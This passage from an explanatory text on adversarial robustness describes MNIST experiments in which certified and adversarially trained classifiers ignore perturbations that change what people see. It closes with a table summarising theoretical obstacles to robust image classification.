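In a test of this effect on MNIST, 40 people labelled altered digits. One network was proved to keep its original label on at least 87% of test digits under L-infinity changes of up to 0.4. On 100 digits that an algorithm had altered within this limit, the network matched the original labels 96% of the time but people's labels only 63% of the time. On 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with people only 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but the label it guaranteed was wrong when the alteration had changed which digit people saw.

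The binary version of the generative classifier by Schott and colleagues also did badly. It matched people's labels on 8% of the digits whose label had changed at this budget, compared with 51% for an undefended network. It resisted large L-infinity changes partly because it didn't respond to changes that people noticed.

Networks can learn to be this invariant because some features are too robust. In MNIST, for instance, the number of bright pixels may help to identify an 8 and hardly changes when the image is altered slightly, but it doesn't determine whether a digit is an 8. Rotating and shifting the training digits made adversarially trained networks agree with people more often, but those trained against large perturbations still did worse than an undefended network.

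A budget of 0.4 on MNIST is far larger than 8/255, so these figures don't carry over to photographs. But the problem begins to appear in photographs too, since some of the successful attacks on the best CIFAR-10 network also changed what people saw. A network that used features as people do would respond to the pineapple and not to the noise, but adversarial training with too large a budget would penalise that response.

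### Which limits a better use of features could escape

The proofs differ in how much room they leave for a network that uses its features better.

| Obstacle | Main assumptions | Could a better use of features escape it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy conflicts with robustness (Tsipras and colleagues) | The attack makes one class look exactly like clean inputs from the other | Not on such data, but the proof does not apply when the classes lie far enough apart |
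| Robustness needs more examples (Schmidt and colleagues) | Two noisy clouds and few examples | Not for the clouds, but rounding removes the cost when every value is one of two |
| Training takes too long (Bubeck and colleagues) | A task built from cryptography, which the learner knows only through examples | Yes, but efficient training cannot find it without outside knowledge |
| The network is too small (Bubeck and Sellke) | Isoperimetry, limited weights, and a close fit to noisy labels | Not at a fixed size, unless the network stops short of fitting the noise |
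| The network ignores real changes (Tramèr and colleagues) | A budget large enough to change what people see | Yes, but training with that budget works against it |
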